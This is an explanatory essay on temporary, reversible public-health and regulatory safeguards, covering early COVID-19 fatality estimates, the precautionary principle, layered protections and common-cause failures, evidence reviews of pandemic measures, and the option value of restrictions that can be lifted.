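# Temporary, reversible safeguards against a threat of unknown severity: time limits or holding until the evidence is in

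## Acting before a threat's severity is known

A temporary safeguard is a measure that a government adopts against a danger it does not yet understand and intends to lift later. Examples include quarantines, school closures and the suspension of a suspect medicine. Governments face the same uncertainty with industrial chemicals and new artificial intelligence (AI) models. They usually adopt several measures together, since each stops only part of the harm. They have to decide when to begin the measures and on what terms to lift them. Often they must begin before anyone knows the threat's severity, meaning the harm it would do if left unchecked.

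Public health authorities have often had to act before they knew how severe a threat was. In the first weeks of an outbreak, they usually have counts of deaths and of people ill enough to see a doctor, and a rough idea of how fast both are growing. They need to know what share of infected people will die, but they cannot calculate it by dividing the number of deaths by the number of patients.

### The early fatality estimates for COVID-19

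By 6 March 2020 researchers had put the risk of death from COVID-19 at between 0.2% and 28%. Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, sorted these estimates by the people they covered. Studies of hospital patients gave 8–28%, calculations from all reported cases 2–8%, and attempts to include every infection 0.2–1.6%. The estimates differed partly because some were of the case fatality ratio (deaths among people with recognised disease) and others of the infection fatality ratio (deaths among everyone infected, with or without symptoms). But even the estimates of the infection fatality ratio differed eightfold. Verity and colleagues expected an epidemic without countermeasures to infect about 80% of a population. In a country of 60 million, that would mean some 96,000 deaths at the lowest infection fatality ratio and 770,000 at the highest.

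Official estimates of COVID-19's fatality rate also varied. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported 2% in late January and 3.4% (3,110 deaths among 90,893 reported cases) on 3 March. A week earlier, it had given a range of 0.7% to 4%, depending on the quality of care, according to KFF's *COVID-19 Mortality Rate 3.4% Globally, WHO Says*. Within China, *Estimating Risk for Death from Coronavirus Disease, China, January–February 2020* put the risk of death as high as 12% at the epicentre and at about 1% in less affected areas.

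Two opposing biases account for much of the uncertainty in early estimates of a disease's fatality rate. Early in an outbreak doctors test the sickest people, so mild cases go uncounted and the disease looks deadlier than it is. But deaths come weeks after diagnosis, so the disease also looks milder than it is while some patients already counted as cases have yet to die. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO Director-General's comments*, a collection of responses to the 3.4% figure, the epidemiologist Christl Donnelly expected the number to rise further if the mix of diagnosed cases stayed the same. Mark Woolhouse pointed to studies suggesting that it was about ten times too high. They were describing different biases, and neither could say what the net error was.

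The delay bias is the easier one to calculate. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015) explained in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* that the estimate is too low by roughly the factor by which the epidemic grows between the report of a case and the report of that patient's death. If the delay is three weeks and cases double every two weeks, the factor is 2 to the power of 3/2, or about 2.8. COVID-19 grew faster than that. Verity and colleagues used a growth rate of 0.14 a day for the early Chinese epidemic, which means that cases doubled about every five days. At that rate, with a lag of only ten days between the two reports, about a quarter of the eventual deaths among the cases reported so far would be on record.

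Missing mild cases are harder to correct for, because the correction needs information from outside the case reports. Verity and colleagues began with a case fatality ratio of 3.67% for mainland China, already adjusted for delay. To estimate how many cases the authorities had missed, they assumed that the virus infected all age groups equally and compared the ages of reported cases with those of the population. This lowered the ratio to 1.38%. To estimate the fatality ratio among all infections, they used test results from six flights that had taken foreign residents out of Wuhan. The tests detected infections in passengers with and without symptoms. The resulting estimate was 0.66%, with a plausible range of 0.39% to 1.33%.

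The cruise ship *Diamond Princess* provided a separate check because the Japanese authorities tested everyone on board. *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* found that 1.3% of infections on the ship were fatal and inferred a rate of about 0.6% for China. The two results agree well, although few people died on the ship and the estimate for the ship ranged from 0.38% to 3.6%.

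These corrections depended on evacuation flights and a quarantined ship, which a health authority cannot count on having. Waiting for better data also gives infections time to multiply, roughly nineteenfold in three weeks without countermeasures at the early Chinese growth rate.

### The two possible errors

An authority that acts before a threat's severity is known can restrict a threat that turns out to be mild (a false positive) or leave a severe one unchecked (a false negative). False negatives tend to do more harm. The harm from a needless closure grows roughly in proportion to how long it lasts, and much of it stops when the closure ends, whereas an unchecked epidemic grows exponentially and causes deaths that can't be reversed.

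The case for acting before a threat's severity is known holds only for restrictions that are fairly short and easy to undo. People lose schooling, jobs and health because of closures, and the longer a closure lasts, the less they recover. An authority cannot reverse a vaccination the way it can lift a closure. In 1976 the United States government began mass vaccination against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the programme caused some deaths.

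The errors also differ in how easy they are to recognise later. When a government leaves a severe disease unchecked, the deaths appear in the statistics. When it imposes restrictions and few people die, the death count alone cannot show whether the disease was mild or the restrictions worked. The Royal Society's *COVID-19* (2023), a review of measures other than drugs and vaccines, reports that governments introduced several measures at once, in a hurry and across whole countries, which made it almost impossible to run trials of any single one. Their haste was reasonable, since such measures were likely to work best while infections were few, but this approach left weaker evidence about which measures had been necessary.

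With new products, the victims of over-caution are hard to see. A patient harmed by a drug may be identifiable, but a patient who dies because a regulator held back a useful drug usually is not. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, connects this with loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a forgone gain of the same size.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They judged four to be false alarms: the 1976 swine flu response, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American maize. They considered about a third of the 88 to be real risks and the science on another third to be unsettled. They concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

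That conclusion relies heavily on the count. A case qualified as a false alarm only if it had actually been regulated and there was at least "high confidence" in evidence that the risk was absent. A critique published by Cambridge Network objects that this confidence was the authors' subjective judgement. Unsettled cases were not counted as false alarms, although some may yet prove to be. Four is therefore better read as a minimum. The study does show that many complaints of overreaction are unsupported when examined, and that the confirmed errors cost mainly money.

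### The terms, and three ways to end a restriction

Six terms recur in what follows.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday health example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | One protective measure among several used together, each of which stops only part of the harm | Opening the windows in a classroom where pupils also wash their hands |
| Restriction | A measure that limits what people or organisations may do, as opposed to advice or treatment | A ban on visitors to a hospital ward with a stomach virus |
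| Reversible | Able to be lifted so that most of what the measure took away comes back; a matter of degree | Closing a swimming pool for a week, which costs swimmers little that they cannot make up |
| Time limit | A date on which a measure ends unless someone acts to renew it; in a statute, a sunset clause | A repeat prescription that lapses unless a doctor renews it |
| Evidence condition | A stated finding on which a measure ends, whatever the date | A notice to boil tap water until samples come back clean |
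| Provisional measure | A measure adopted on incomplete evidence, with a duty to seek more evidence and to review it | Taking a batch of eggs off sale on suspicion of salmonella while a laboratory tests it |

A safeguard can be both a layer of protection and a restriction, like a compulsory mask, or only a layer, like a voluntary vaccine. How much protection several layers give together depends on whether they fail independently. Being able to lift a restriction is valuable in itself because it keeps choices open until more is known.

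A restriction can end on a set date, on a finding, or on a date that the authority may extend if the situation meets a stated test. A closure order might last fourteen days, while a notice to boil water lasts until tests show the water is safe. An order might also lapse after a month unless hospitals are still more than, say, 90% full.

The most important difference between a time limit and an evidence condition is what happens when the evidence does not arrive. A measure with a fixed end date lapses, while one with an evidence condition stays in force. If the end date can be renewed, the outcome depends on the test for renewal. Without new evidence, the measure ends if renewal requires proof that the danger persists, but it can continue if renewal requires only that nobody has shown the danger to be over.

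A restriction with a fixed end date can expire without agreement about the science. Anyone who wants it to continue has to argue for it again, and the people living under it can plan. If the restriction instead lasts until there is a finding, the authority may be slow to produce one because its powers would then end. Some questions about a new disease may also stay open for years.

On the other hand, an end date chosen in the first weeks is a guess about how long the research will take, made when the least is known. The virus does not become milder because the order expires. If the restriction was holding back a severe outbreak, lifting it on schedule can undo much of what people's sacrifices achieved.

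European policy leans towards keeping temporary safeguards until the evidence is in, rather than setting time limits. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes the provisional nature of such measures as "not bound up with a time limit" but with the development of scientific knowledge. The Commission warned governments against using budgets or political priorities to excuse excessive delay in the research, but set no general deadline to enforce this.

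A recent case from Siberia shows how much depends on who makes the finding. On 2 October 2026 a 28-year-old employee of a plague research institute in Irkutsk died of pneumonia of unknown origin, and press reports mentioned plague. UNN's *Russia has allegedly already overcome the plague and lifted the quarantine* reported that the authorities isolated about 200 contacts, quarantined several medical facilities and required masks at an aluminium plant. Six days later the regional governor announced that the measures were complete. Xinhua's *Russia lifts preventive measures in Irkutsk after pneumonia death* (2026) reported that nearly 5,000 laboratory tests had found no dangerous pathogens.

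The finding concerned spread and did not establish what had killed the woman, and the WHO still lacked the information to assess the risk fully. The official figures also differed slightly. According to a Russian note that the WHO relayed on 6 October, reported in Global News' *Possible pneumonic plague case*, monitoring was complete for 100% of contacts. The national health watchdog's figure for the following day, in Xinhua's report, was "more than 90 percent". The decision to lift the measures may well have been right, but outsiders largely had to trust the evidence given by the government that had imposed them.

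### The weak and the strong precautionary principle

The usual justification for acting on incomplete evidence is the precautionary principle, which has no agreed wording. Sunstein traces it to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and notes variations of it in at least fourteen international documents, with quite different requirements.

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. The standard example is the Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form forbids an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 came close to this, stating that where possible harms are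 not fully understood, "the activities should not proceed". The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of scientists, officials and activists in 1998, placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

Sunstein considers the weak form sensible, even a truism, and the strong form useless as a guide. He argues that every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against uncertain risks forbids them all. In the first weeks of an outbreak, for example, nobody can show that keeping schools open is safe, or that closing them is.

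Sachs (2011) uses American chemicals law to argue that the strong form is not too vague to give practical guidance. Existing law gives him some support. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* notes that consumers in the European Union usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but that medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions and need approval before they are sold. This works because there is an applicant who wants something, can pay for tests and knows roughly what the tests must show. Sunstein's point still partly holds, since patients can suffer while they wait for a good drug. An epidemic has no such applicant, and the activities to be restricted are those of ordinary life.

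Temporary measures rely on the weak form of the precautionary principle. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on exports of British beef during the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease"), ruling that where the existence or extent of a health risk is uncertain, European institutions need not wait until its seriousness is fully apparent. The weak form only permits a government to act. It does not settle how strict a measure should be or how long it should last, so treaties and statutes add duties of review.

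The rule for ending a measure can also shift it from the weak principle to the strong one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a measure stays in place as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society. A government may therefore lift a restriction while the science is unsettled if it judges the remaining risk tolerable. Without the second condition, the restriction would last until somebody proved safety, as the strong principle requires.

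## How imperfect protections combine

Masks leak, tests miss cases and some people break quarantine. How strict each measure has to be depends on their combined effect.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered protection grew out of the study of disasters in the 1980s, including the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the gas leak at Bhopal. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason traced such disasters to many causes occurring together, each necessary but none sufficient by itself. In *Human error* (2000), he likened an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through them all.

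The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, as when the Chernobyl operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build in, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target, because an organisation can find and repair them before an accident, while the next slip is hard to foresee in detail. In an epidemic, wearing a mask below the nose would be an active failure, and a shortage of test kits would be a latent condition.

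Mackay (2020), in *The Swiss Cheese Respiratory Virus Defence*, adapted the picture to the pandemic. The graphic shows virus particles meeting a row of slices, including distancing, masks, ventilation, testing and tracing, and later vaccines, with fewer particles left after each. Mackay, a virologist at the University of Queensland, explained it in an interview that appeared in The Irish Times' *The Swiss cheese model of Covid-19 defence*. A single layer can have many holes. For example, a mask may fit badly or be too loosely woven. The graphic also includes a "misinformation mouse", which can gnaw new holes in any slice.

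Protections against an industrial accident, such as one at a reactor, either stop the hazard or let it through. In an epidemic, the virus has a new chance at every contact, so some infections will get past any number of layers of protection, and an authority needs to know how many.

### Multiplying what each layer lets through

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If the layers work independently, the share of transmission that gets past all of them is the product of the shares that each lets through:

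R with layers = R without layers × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

Here c₁ is the fraction by which the first layer cuts transmission, c₂ the fraction for the second, and so on.

Suppose that R is 3 and that four layers cut transmission by 30%, 25%, 35% and 20%. They let through 70%, 75%, 65% and 80%, and the product of these shares is 0.273. R falls to 3 × 0.273, or about 0.82, so the outbreak shrinks. We multiply the shares because each layer can act only on the transmission that the others let through. Adding the four cuts would give an impossible reduction of 110%.

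Removing any one of the four layers lets the outbreak grow again. The table shows the number of new cases in the tenth generation of infection, starting from 100 cases. The tenth generation comes about seven weeks after the start if each generation takes five days. The figures don't include the effect of immunity that would build up in a large outbreak.

| Layers in place | R | New cases in the tenth generation |
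|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.82 | 14 |
| All except the 20% layer | 1.02 | 126 |
| All except the 25% layer | 1.09 | 241 |
| All except the 30% layer | 1.17 | 481 |
| All except the 35% layer | 1.26 | 1,009 |
| None | 3.00 | 5.9 million |

The 20% layer is the weakest of the four, but it determines whether the outbreak shrinks because the other three have already brought R close to 1. From 1.02, any further cut of more than about 2.3% is enough, although a 3% cut would make cases fall very slowly. If the other layers had brought R down only to 2, the 20% layer would have left it at 1.6. A small effect in a trial therefore cannot settle whether a measure is worth having, because that depends on what other measures are in place.

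In The Wall Street Journal's *How the Swiss Cheese Model Can Help Us Beat Covid-19* (2020), the physician and sociologist Nicholas Christakis calculated that R would fall from 2.4 to about 1.35 if half the population wore masks that were 50% effective. The multiplication rule gives this figure if masks cut transmission by a quarter at the infected person's end and by another quarter at the other person's, since 2.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 1.35. He estimated that 100 cases at the start of a month would become 584 by the end, compared with 31,280 without masks. But the outbreak would continue because R would still be above 1. Christakis blamed the 2020 White House outbreak on the same mistake of relying on one layer, in that case testing.

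### When layers fail together

The multiplication rule holds only if the layers fail independently, and the cheese picture makes that easy to assume. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they happen to line up. In practice one event can open holes in several slices, which engineers call a common-cause failure. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives an example from surgery. Three checks protect a patient from an operation on the wrong side of the body: the label on the X-ray, a mark the surgeon makes when they first meet, and a second look at the records in the operating theatre. In an emergency all three can fail because a hurried technician mislabels the film, the surgeon first meets the patient in theatre, and nobody has time for a proper second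 look.

A small shared cause can undo much of the benefit of a second layer. Suppose two layers each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. Now suppose a shared cause disables both 5% of the time, and each layer's separate failures bring its total to 10%. They then fail together about 5.3% of the time. Testing either layer alone would show the same 10% failure rate as before, even though the pair fails about five times as often. Adding a third layer with the same weakness lowers the joint failure rate only to about 5.0%, whereas three independent layers would fail together 0.1% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to the safeguards around an AI model if a single trick gets past them all.

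Falling compliance is one such cause in an epidemic. People who tire of restrictions or stop trusting the government may relax several precautions in the same month. If each of the four layers in the earlier example loses a fifth of its effect, the cuts become 24%, 20%, 28% and 16%, and R rises from 0.82 to 1.10. A survey of any one layer would show only a modest decline.

The combined effect of precautions also depends on who follows them. Suppose two precautions each halve a person's risk, and half the population follows each. If people choose independently, the average risk falls to 56% of what it was. If the same people follow both, it falls only to 62.5%, because the other half has no protection. If everyone follows exactly one, it falls to 50%. So dependence between layers can also help, when one covers the people another misses.

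A more transmissible variant is harder to control with the same layers because its starting R is higher. The four layers in the example can hold R below 1 only if it starts below about 3.7. A variant 25% more transmissible than the original virus would exceed that limit, even if every mask and quarantine worked as well as before. The Royal Society found that measures controlled the virus less well as it became more transmissible during the pandemic, and that Omicron was hard to contain even with the strictest measures. It also found that measures generally worked better when case numbers were low, because people encountered the virus less often. The remaining measures therefore protect people less well once an outbreak begins to escape control.

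### What the Royal Society's reviews found

The Royal Society commissioned six reviews of the evidence, one for each type of measure. Five covered how much the measures reduced transmission, and the sixth covered how well official communication in the United Kingdom had persuaded people to comply.

| Type of measure | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Masks | Generally reduced transmission. Respirators (close-fitting masks that filter fine particles) did better than surgical masks, mainly in studies from healthcare settings. Mandates did better than voluntary use. |
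| Distancing and lockdowns | The most effective type, with larger effects from stricter rules. The effects of school closures varied. |
| Testing, tracing and isolation | Fewer deaths in several countries that traced contacts widely and isolated them. |
| Border controls | Quarantine on arrival worked best. Early bans on travellers from particular countries probably helped for a short time. Temperature checks had no meaningful effect. |
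| Changes to buildings and cleaning | Ventilation, air treatment and lower occupancy reduced transmission in particular settings. There was too little evidence on surface cleaning or screens. |
| Communication (United Kingdom only) | Good enough to secure high compliance. Trust, clarity and consistency mattered. |

These findings differ in strength. The case against temperature checks is useful because it identifies a layer that authorities can drop. The top ranking for distancing rests on many studies but few good ones. Paul, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out in *Royal Society report*, a critique of the review, that the review's own researchers rated 334 of the 338 distancing studies as low or very low in quality and the other four as moderate. Two of those four concerned schoolchildren and gym members.

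The critics cite two randomised trials of masks among the general public. A Danish trial found no significant effect, and one in Bangladeshi villages, which combined masks with training, found a reduction of about 10% in symptomatic infections. Both results are well below what Christakis's example assumed, though trials that hand out or promote masks measure how people use them as well as how well they filter. By the arithmetic above, a 10% reduction can still bring R below 1 if the other layers have already brought it close.

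The Royal Society also examined Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea, which kept infections very low for about the first 18 months. They used different combinations of measures. New Zealand relied on tight entry rules, 14 days of quarantine for arrivals, and lockdowns whenever the virus got in. By 8 June 2020 it had lifted all domestic measures, after 1,504 cases and 22 deaths. South Korea had reformed its preparations after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. It used drive-through testing, warned people who had been near a case by using mobile-phone location data, and avoided an early lockdown.

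Hong Kong isolated people for 21 days if they tested positive and for 14 days if they were contacts. Laboratory tests confirmed only an estimated 27% of the city's infections, so isolation alone cannot explain its success. The city also required masks in public, closed schools, banned large events and limited restaurant hours. The multiplication rule would predict this result, since a layer that misses most cases can still contribute to a package that works.

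The Royal Society chose case studies of places where infections had stayed low, so they show that strict combinations of measures could hold the virus back for more than a year in some places, but not how often this works. Paul and colleagues name Peru and Ecuador as countries with severe restrictions and very high death rates. The Royal Society cautioned that other countries could not simply copy the results, and New Zealand's isolation and small population make it an unusual example.

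The critics also argue that the restrictions only postponed infections. In March and April 2022, when Omicron spread widely in Hong Kong, about 0.12% of the population died with COVID-19, and the peak in excess deaths was more than three times Sweden's in spring 2020. But most of the dead were elderly and unvaccinated. Elsewhere, Delta and Omicron did little harm to most fully vaccinated people. Hong Kong's combined measures had delayed the epidemic until vaccines were available, but vaccination was lowest among the people most likely to die.

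### The price of starting everything at once

When several measures begin together, their joint effect may be clear while their separate effects remain unknown. If R falls from 3 to 0.82, an authority can calculate that the measures together reduced transmission to 27.3% of its earlier level. Because the effects multiply, four measures that cut transmission by 30%, 25%, 35% and 20% would produce that result, but so would one that cut it by 65% and three that cut it by 8% each. In the second case the authority could lift any one of the three weak measures and R would stay below 1, but it cannot tell from the total which case it is in.

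This is the main reason packages showed clearer effects than single measures in the Royal Society's evidence. Studies that seem to isolate one measure often test several together. The trial of Britain's contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight, which the review counts as strong evidence for such apps, tested the app alongside a publicity campaign and manual tracing.

Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2022) measured how common the problem was in *Problems with evidence assessment in COVID-19 health policy impact evaluation*. They found 36 peer-reviewed articles published by 26 November 2020 whose main purpose was to estimate a COVID-19 policy's effect on infections, deaths or similar outcomes. They set aside nine with unsuitable designs, eight of which simply compared outcomes before and after the policy. Three reviewers then assessed each of the other 27, first separately and then together.

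Only three of the 27 studies dealt adequately with other changes happening at the same time, and only five used a suitable mathematical form for the epidemic's course. A common fault was treating case counts as if they rose in a straight line. Most studies did better on simpler points, with 20 showing the outcome properly on a graph and 19 allowing for the delay between a policy and its effect. None of the full set of 36 studies was a randomised trial, and the reviewers judged four of them capable of identifying the policy's effect.

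The number of studies that passed depends on the reviewers' judgement. In the 2021 preprint of the review, Haber and colleagues reported that 45% of the individual ratings were favourable before discussion and that only 11% of the studies passed afterwards. Reviewers agreed little at first, and other teams might have passed a few more studies. The sample also left out preprints and modelling studies. A more lenient team would probably not have reversed the finding on simultaneous changes, since the reviewers raised that objection to nearly every study.

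A poor study of a policy is weak evidence either way. Haber and colleagues stress that the shortage of strong studies does not imply that the policies had no effect. They suggest that researchers have a better chance of finding out what a whole package of policies did, or what happened when governments lifted measures, because fewer things change at once when measures are lifted.

Newer research has moved towards studying packages of measures. In *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025) estimated the overall effect of successive sets of measures, partly because measures interact and because immunity, new variants and the seasons also alter transmission over a long epidemic. Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the British evidence in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical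 interventions as implemented in the UK*. Two years after the Royal Society's report, they started from the premise that the effectiveness of these measures "remains uncertain".

Reviews that rank single measures find that the ranking shifts. In *Non-pharmaceutical interventions in containing COVID-19 pandemic after the roll-out of coronavirus vaccines*, He, Chen and colleagues ranked testing policies, workplace closures and limits on gatherings highest, but the effects differed between periods and countries. A measure's place in one ranking is therefore a poor guide to what it will add to a different package. He, Chen and colleagues also concluded that non-pharmaceutical measures did more than vaccination to control the pandemic early in the vaccine programme and against Omicron.

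An authority could learn more by starting measures on different dates, or in different regions, but more people would be infected while measures were held back. At the early Chinese growth rate, delaying one measure for a week could let infections grow by up to 2.7 times, depending on how much the other measures slowed the spread. Random assignment by region would give the clearest answer. The Royal Society noted that in 2020 researchers had ready-made protocols for drug trials but not for trials of social measures. It recommended preparing protocols before the next pandemic, though it expected most of the evidence to remain observational. *Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* also recommends practical designs that fit the way health authorities introduce measures. Even with such preparation, delaying a measure would allow more infections, but an authority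 that cannot reach every district on the same day could at least draw lots for the order.

### The social costs left out of the count

Paul and colleagues' more basic complaint is that the Royal Society's review considered only transmission. A government choosing a policy must also consider its cost, fairness, public acceptance and long-term effects. They compare the review's approach to praising a leaky nuclear power station for its low carbon emissions. The harms they list include lost schooling, lost income, worse mental health and disrupted medical care, with much of the burden falling on children and the poor.

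The Royal Society had said openly that it was leaving economic and social effects to the public inquiries, so it cannot fairly be accused of concealing the omission. It also recommended that future assessments weigh harms as well as benefits, as drug regulators do with side effects. The critics are still right that "effective" in the review means only that a measure reduced transmission, which does not show that a lockdown's benefits outweighed its harms.

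The critics' evidence has the same weakness they find in the review. They report that countries with stricter lockdowns had more excess deaths between 2020 and 2022, but governments also tighten restrictions because deaths are rising, so the correlation does not show which caused which. They cite Nicaragua and Tanzania as countries that avoided catastrophe without lockdowns, but concede that neither has reliable mortality statistics. Sweden is a stronger example because it had no general lockdown, and over three years its death rate from all causes was lower than in most of Europe. But Sweden did limit public gatherings, and many Swedes kept their distance voluntarily, so it is better evidence for lighter measures than for none.

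Haber and colleagues expect estimates of the harm done by restrictions to be about as weak as estimates of the benefits, because both come from the same months, when so much changed at once. Some of the losses would have occurred without any orders. Christakis quotes the historian John of Ephesus on the plague of Justinian, when buying and selling ceased and shops closed as people tried to avoid infection. Blaming the whole 2020 recession on government restrictions therefore overstates the harm they did, though nobody has established by how much.

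The multiplication rule does offer one way to reduce disruption. Suppose the 35% layer in the earlier example is a closure of workplaces and schools. Without it, R is 1.26. Two less disruptive measures that each cut transmission by 12%, such as better ventilation and paid sick leave, would bring R down to about 0.98. Christakis argued more generally that a country with enough other layers in place may not need stay-at-home orders or school closures. But to make the exchange safely, an authority has to know roughly how much each layer contributes, and an R of 0.98 leaves almost no room for error.

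## What a restriction that can be lifted is worth

An ordinary comparison of average costs leaves out the advantage of being able to lift a restriction after learning more. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value."

### Where the idea comes from

The theory began with work on land development that nobody can undo, the subject of Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Sunstein (2008), *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts their example of a virgin redwood forest that an authority can keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If the authority keeps the forest and later learns that timber matters more, it can still log. If it logs first, it cannot restore the forest, whatever it learns later. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authority should reduce its estimate of the expected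 benefits of logging to account for the options that logging destroys. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. Write B₂(0, θ) for the second-period benefit if the land is still wild and B₂(1, θ) for the benefit if it is developed, where θ stands for whatever nobody yet knows. An analyst who ignores learning picks the alternative with the higher average benefit. An authority that has kept the land wild can wait until it knows θ and then pick the better alternative. Option value is the difference between the two results:

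Option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Here E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. The result is never negative, because choosing separately in each case is at least as good as making one choice for all of them. It is zero if the same choice would be best whatever θ turns out to be. It can be positive even if nobody dislikes risk. Fisher remarks that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done so.

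Many economists call this "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept that does depend on risk aversion. The OECD notes that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn more, so a restriction on a threat that nobody can study would have none, however easy it was to lift.

### A worked example with two periods

Suppose a threat lasts two periods and has a 10% chance of being severe. A severe threat does 100 units of damage if it is unrestricted at any time, and a mild one does none. The restriction prevents all damage from the threat while it is in force, but itself does 6 units of damage each period. At the end of the first period the government learns whether the threat is severe.

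| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 × 100 | 10 |
| Restrict for both periods | 6 + 6 | 12 |
| Restrict, then lift if the threat proves mild | 6 + 0.1 × 6 | 6.6 |

Restricting costs less than doing nothing if the government can lift the restriction, because it then has to keep the restriction for the second period in only one case out of ten. An analyst who compared only the first two policies would recommend doing nothing.

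The option value is 12 − 6.6 = 5.4. Fisher's formula gives the same figure. Without news, the cheapest choice for the second period is to keep the restriction at a cost of 6, since lifting it has an expected loss of 10. With news, the second period costs 0.6 on average, or 5.4 less. The government's overall gain from the prospect of news is only 3.4, because without that prospect its best policy would be to do nothing, at a cost of 10.

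The news may not come on time. If it arrives after the first period with probability q, and the government otherwise keeps the restriction, the expected cost is

6 + q × 0.6 + (1 − q) × 6 = 12 − 5.4q

This is below 10 only when q is above about 0.37. A government that does no research therefore weakens its own case for restricting, and some treaties legally require research.

Suppose the first period ends without an answer. Keeping the restriction costs another 6, while lifting it exposes people to an expected loss of 10. The government should keep it, even though the total cost of 12 is more than the expected cost of 10 from never starting. A rule that automatically ended the restriction if no answer had come would cost 16 − 9.4q. That is more than holding costs at any q below 1, and more than doing nothing costs unless q is above 0.64.

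This comparison assumes that the whole danger remains when the restriction ends. If better treatment had halved the possible damage in the meantime, the average damage from lifting the restriction would be only 5, and the restriction should end even though nobody knew how severe the threat was.

A government could also wait and restrict only if the threat proves severe. If a share f of the damage happens before the answer arrives, the expected loss is 0.1 × (100f + 6), or 10f + 0.6. If the answer is certain to arrive after one period, waiting has a lower expected loss than restricting at once whenever f is below 0.6. A chemical that builds up over decades may do little of its damage during a year of study, but an epidemic that grows like early COVID-19 leaves much less time.

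### When the restriction hides the answer

Whether the government learns how severe a threat is can depend on what it does. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead. Hanemann (1985) calls this independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value*. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier examined the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, brings new information, so the argument for holding back can disappear.

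Restrictions on daily life fall somewhere between the two. While schools are closed, researchers can study how deadly a virus is but learn little about how fast it would spread in open ones. In the worked example, suppose that q is only 0.3 with everything closed. Restricting then leads to a loss of about 10.4, slightly more than doing nothing. If deliberately reopening one district with 5% of the population raised q to 0.9, and the infection stayed in that district, the loss would fall to about 7.1, plus at most 0.5 for the expected damage there.

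### When expected news is a reason for less caution

The worked example offers only two choices in each period, and the first decision affects the second only by keeping an option open or closing it. Many real decisions are instead about how much exposure to allow, and the prospect of learning can then be a reason to allow either more or less at first.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether a society should consume less of a possibly toxic product now if scientists will know more about the risk later. They compared two societies over two periods. Both face the same risk, but only in one will scientists know more by the second period. Part of what people consume in the first period remains in their bodies or the environment in the second, when any harm appears in proportion to the total.

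Better information will allow a better choice later, so the society expects to be better off and has less reason to make sacrifices today. But its later consumption will also depend on what the scientists find, which makes the future less predictable, and cautious people save more when the future is less predictable.

The balance depends on two properties of the utility function v, which describes how much people value each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. Gollier and colleagues proved that, for a threat that is either mild or severe, better information justifies more caution now if P is greater than 2A and less caution if P is less than 2A. The same condition holds for small risks, but there is often no general answer for wider classes of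 risk.

In the standard case of constant relative risk aversion, written γ, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x at consumption level x, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that γ would have to be about 30 to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. If the estimates above 1 are right, expecting new evidence is a reason to consume more of the suspect product now.

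Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution. Gollier and colleagues ran simulations in which society could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of good information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 when the stock was removable and to less than 2 when it was not. With γ at 1, information made no difference until the limit on removal became binding, and then it reduced consumption. With γ at 2, the two effects opposed each other, and the net result changed direction as the information improved. Gollier and Treich concluded in a later survey, *Option Value and Precaution*, that the advice to take precautions because more knowledge is coming has a weak economic basis, although the irreversibility effect supports it.

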